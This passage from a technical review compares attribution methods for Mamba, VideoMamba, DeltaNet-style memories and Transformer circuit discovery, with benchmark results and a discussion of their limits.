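The most informative comparison is between the two Mamba rows, because the Transformer is a different network and may react differently to hidden pixels. Including the whole block clearly helped. In a separate ablation of the pixel-assignment test, leaving out the convolution lowered the score from 79.6% to 70.0%, and leaving out the gate lowered it to 75.1%. An exact account of the memory therefore explains only part of the layer. The pixel-assignment test assumes that the network relies on the object, which may be false.

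### Should the gates get credit?

The tables treat the gates as given, and *MambaLRP* makes the same choice in layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides credit equally only at the gate on a block's output. Inside the memory, it treats the coefficients as constants, so all the credit goes to the stored content, as in the signal-takes-all rule for LSTMs.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced this rule because gradient times input gave scores that did not add up to the output. They then removed image regions in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves for the predicted class's logit. MambaLRP scored 4.715, compared with 2.676 for an earlier attention-based method and 1.217 for integrated gradients. The score fell to 0.144 without the rule for the memory, but only to 4.022 without the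 rule for the output gate.

This shows that treating the coefficients as constants works much better than crediting them according to their gradients, but there are other ways to credit them. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) explains the difference between the logits for an image and a reference image, such as random noise. When several factors of a product change together, the method divides their joint effect equally among them, so the gates get part of the credit.

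In the same kind of test on VMamba, an image version of Mamba, MambaLIFT scored 4.160 against MambaLRP's 3.876 on the smaller model and 3.810 against 3.716 on the larger one. These scores came from replacing pixels with the average colour. When pixels were blurred instead, MambaLIFT met only the weaker standards of being no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent to it on the larger. Crediting the gates therefore seems workable, but there is limited evidence that it improves the ranking of pixels.

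Kakati and Puhan also tried three rules for carrying credit back through the memory. One used the retention coefficients from the actual image, another used those from the reference, and the main version used their average. All three gave complete attributions, but the rankings from the first two had correlations of 0.94 and 0.54 with those from the main version. The choice of reference also affected the rankings, and those obtained with the average colour and with black had a correlation of 0.11.

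They then tested whether the credit assigned to memory predicted the effect of removing that memory. At every step, they replaced the state carried over from the previous step with the corresponding state from the reference run. The table gives averages over 250 images, as a percentage of the logit difference being explained.

| Reference | Credit assigned to memory | Drop in logit after replacing the carried state |
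|---|---|---|
| Noise | 30 | −29 |
| Average colour | 10 | −25 |
| Blurred image | 56 | 15 |

A negative drop means that the logit rose. With noise as the reference, the method attributed 30% of the difference in favour of the class to memory, yet replacing the carried state raised that class's logit. Across images, the correlation between the memory's attributed share and the effect of replacing it was 0.42 to 0.45. The replacement can create unusual internal states, so its effect is an imperfect measure of the memory's importance. But for very small changes, the attribution and the effect agreed almost exactly, which suggests that the disagreement comes from how the rest of the network responds to large changes.

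### Retained writes in video models

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) apply the retained-write formula directly to VideoMamba, which classifies video clips. They decompose the memory at the position where the classifier reads it and estimate each write's effect on the logit. The sum is exact within a block but approximate across blocks, because the method ignores how later blocks transform the output of earlier ones.

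They ran one test that added the most relevant parts of a clip first and another that removed them first, then measured the gap between the two curves, where a larger gap is better.

| Dataset | Frames: READ | Frames: MambaLRP | Regions within frames: READ | Regions within frames: MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something V2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.364 | 0.451 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.536 |
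| COIN | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.467 | 0.564 |

READ was better than MambaLRP at finding the important frames on two of the three datasets, but MambaLRP was better at finding the important regions on all three. READ needs no backward pass, and one version of it uses 0.06 GB of extra memory, compared with about 7 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

The frame scores also show the effect of fading. One of VideoMamba's scans runs backwards, so the classifier reads the memory just after the first frame. In 300 Kinetics clips, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest 67% of the time and READ 28% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. READ's figure is lower partly because it divides each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much could reach the classifier from that position. This correction removes some of the advantage of recent frames, but it could also hide any real tendency of the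 network to rely more on them.

### Memories that erase selectively

Another family of networks makes forgetting depend on content. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives the update for DeltaNet, which first removes part of what the memory holds under the current key and then stores the new value there. With $\eta_t$ as the strength of the write,

$$
S_t = S_{t-1}\big(I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \eta_t v_t k_t^\top .
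$$

The memory is still an exact sum of past writes, but the retention factor is now a product of matrices. If $\eta_t$ is 1, a new write erases everything stored under the same key and leaves anything stored under a perpendicular key unchanged. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much of a write remains.

A retained write can also affect the output with a reversed sign, which is impossible in an LSTM cell. Suppose the first key is (1, 0) and the query is (0, 1), so the query does not retrieve the first value. A second write with key (0.707, 0.707) and strength 1 changes the first value's weight from 0 to −0.5, because it removes only part of the first write and the query retrieves what remains.

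Gated DeltaNet adds an ordinary forget gate, which *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) describes as a way to clear the memory quickly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces credit through such memories in Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that also has attention layers. It compares the model's score for a fixed response with and without the chosen prompt words, and divides the difference among those words.

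Word-deletion tests compared DeltaTrace's scores with those from FlashTrace, an earlier method. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. These results cover the whole model, so they don't show how accurately DeltaTrace divides credit inside the recurrent memory.

### Contextual decomposition in Transformers

A Transformer has no cell state, but we can still follow one part of its activity separately from the rest. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues track the output of one attention head, a component that gathers information from other positions in the text, instead of a phrase. The phrase part $\beta$ starts as the head's output on the current text minus its average output over a set of texts, and the remainder $\gamma$ starts as that average. The method then follows both parts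 through the later layers.

Each later attention head compares queries with keys to get the weights for combining values. Hsu and colleagues split the queries, keys and values with the bias rule from agglomerative contextual decomposition. They compute the phrase part of the attention scores from only the phrase parts of the queries and keys, apply softmax to those scores alone, and multiply the resulting weights by the phrase part of the values. Everything else goes to the remainder. Kersten and colleagues used the same softmax rule, and it has the same drawback.

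To build a circuit, the algorithm first finds the heads with the largest effect on the output, then the heads that most affect those, and removes any that prove unnecessary. It measures a head's effect on other heads by dividing the size of $\beta$ by the size of $\gamma$, a ratio that ignores whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

Hsu and colleagues tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand: identifying the indirect object of a sentence, comparing numbers, and completing the documentation of a program. The method separated heads inside the known circuits from those outside them with an average area under the ROC curve of 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while an earlier method that tests components by replacing their activations often took hours.

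They also replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit to test whether the circuit could work alone. The circuit matched the full model's performance with fewer heads than a faster gradient-based method needed, although circuits found by hand did better than circuits of the same size from either method. Like the word-deletion tests, this experiment checks which parts the method selects, not the size of the contributions it assigns to them.
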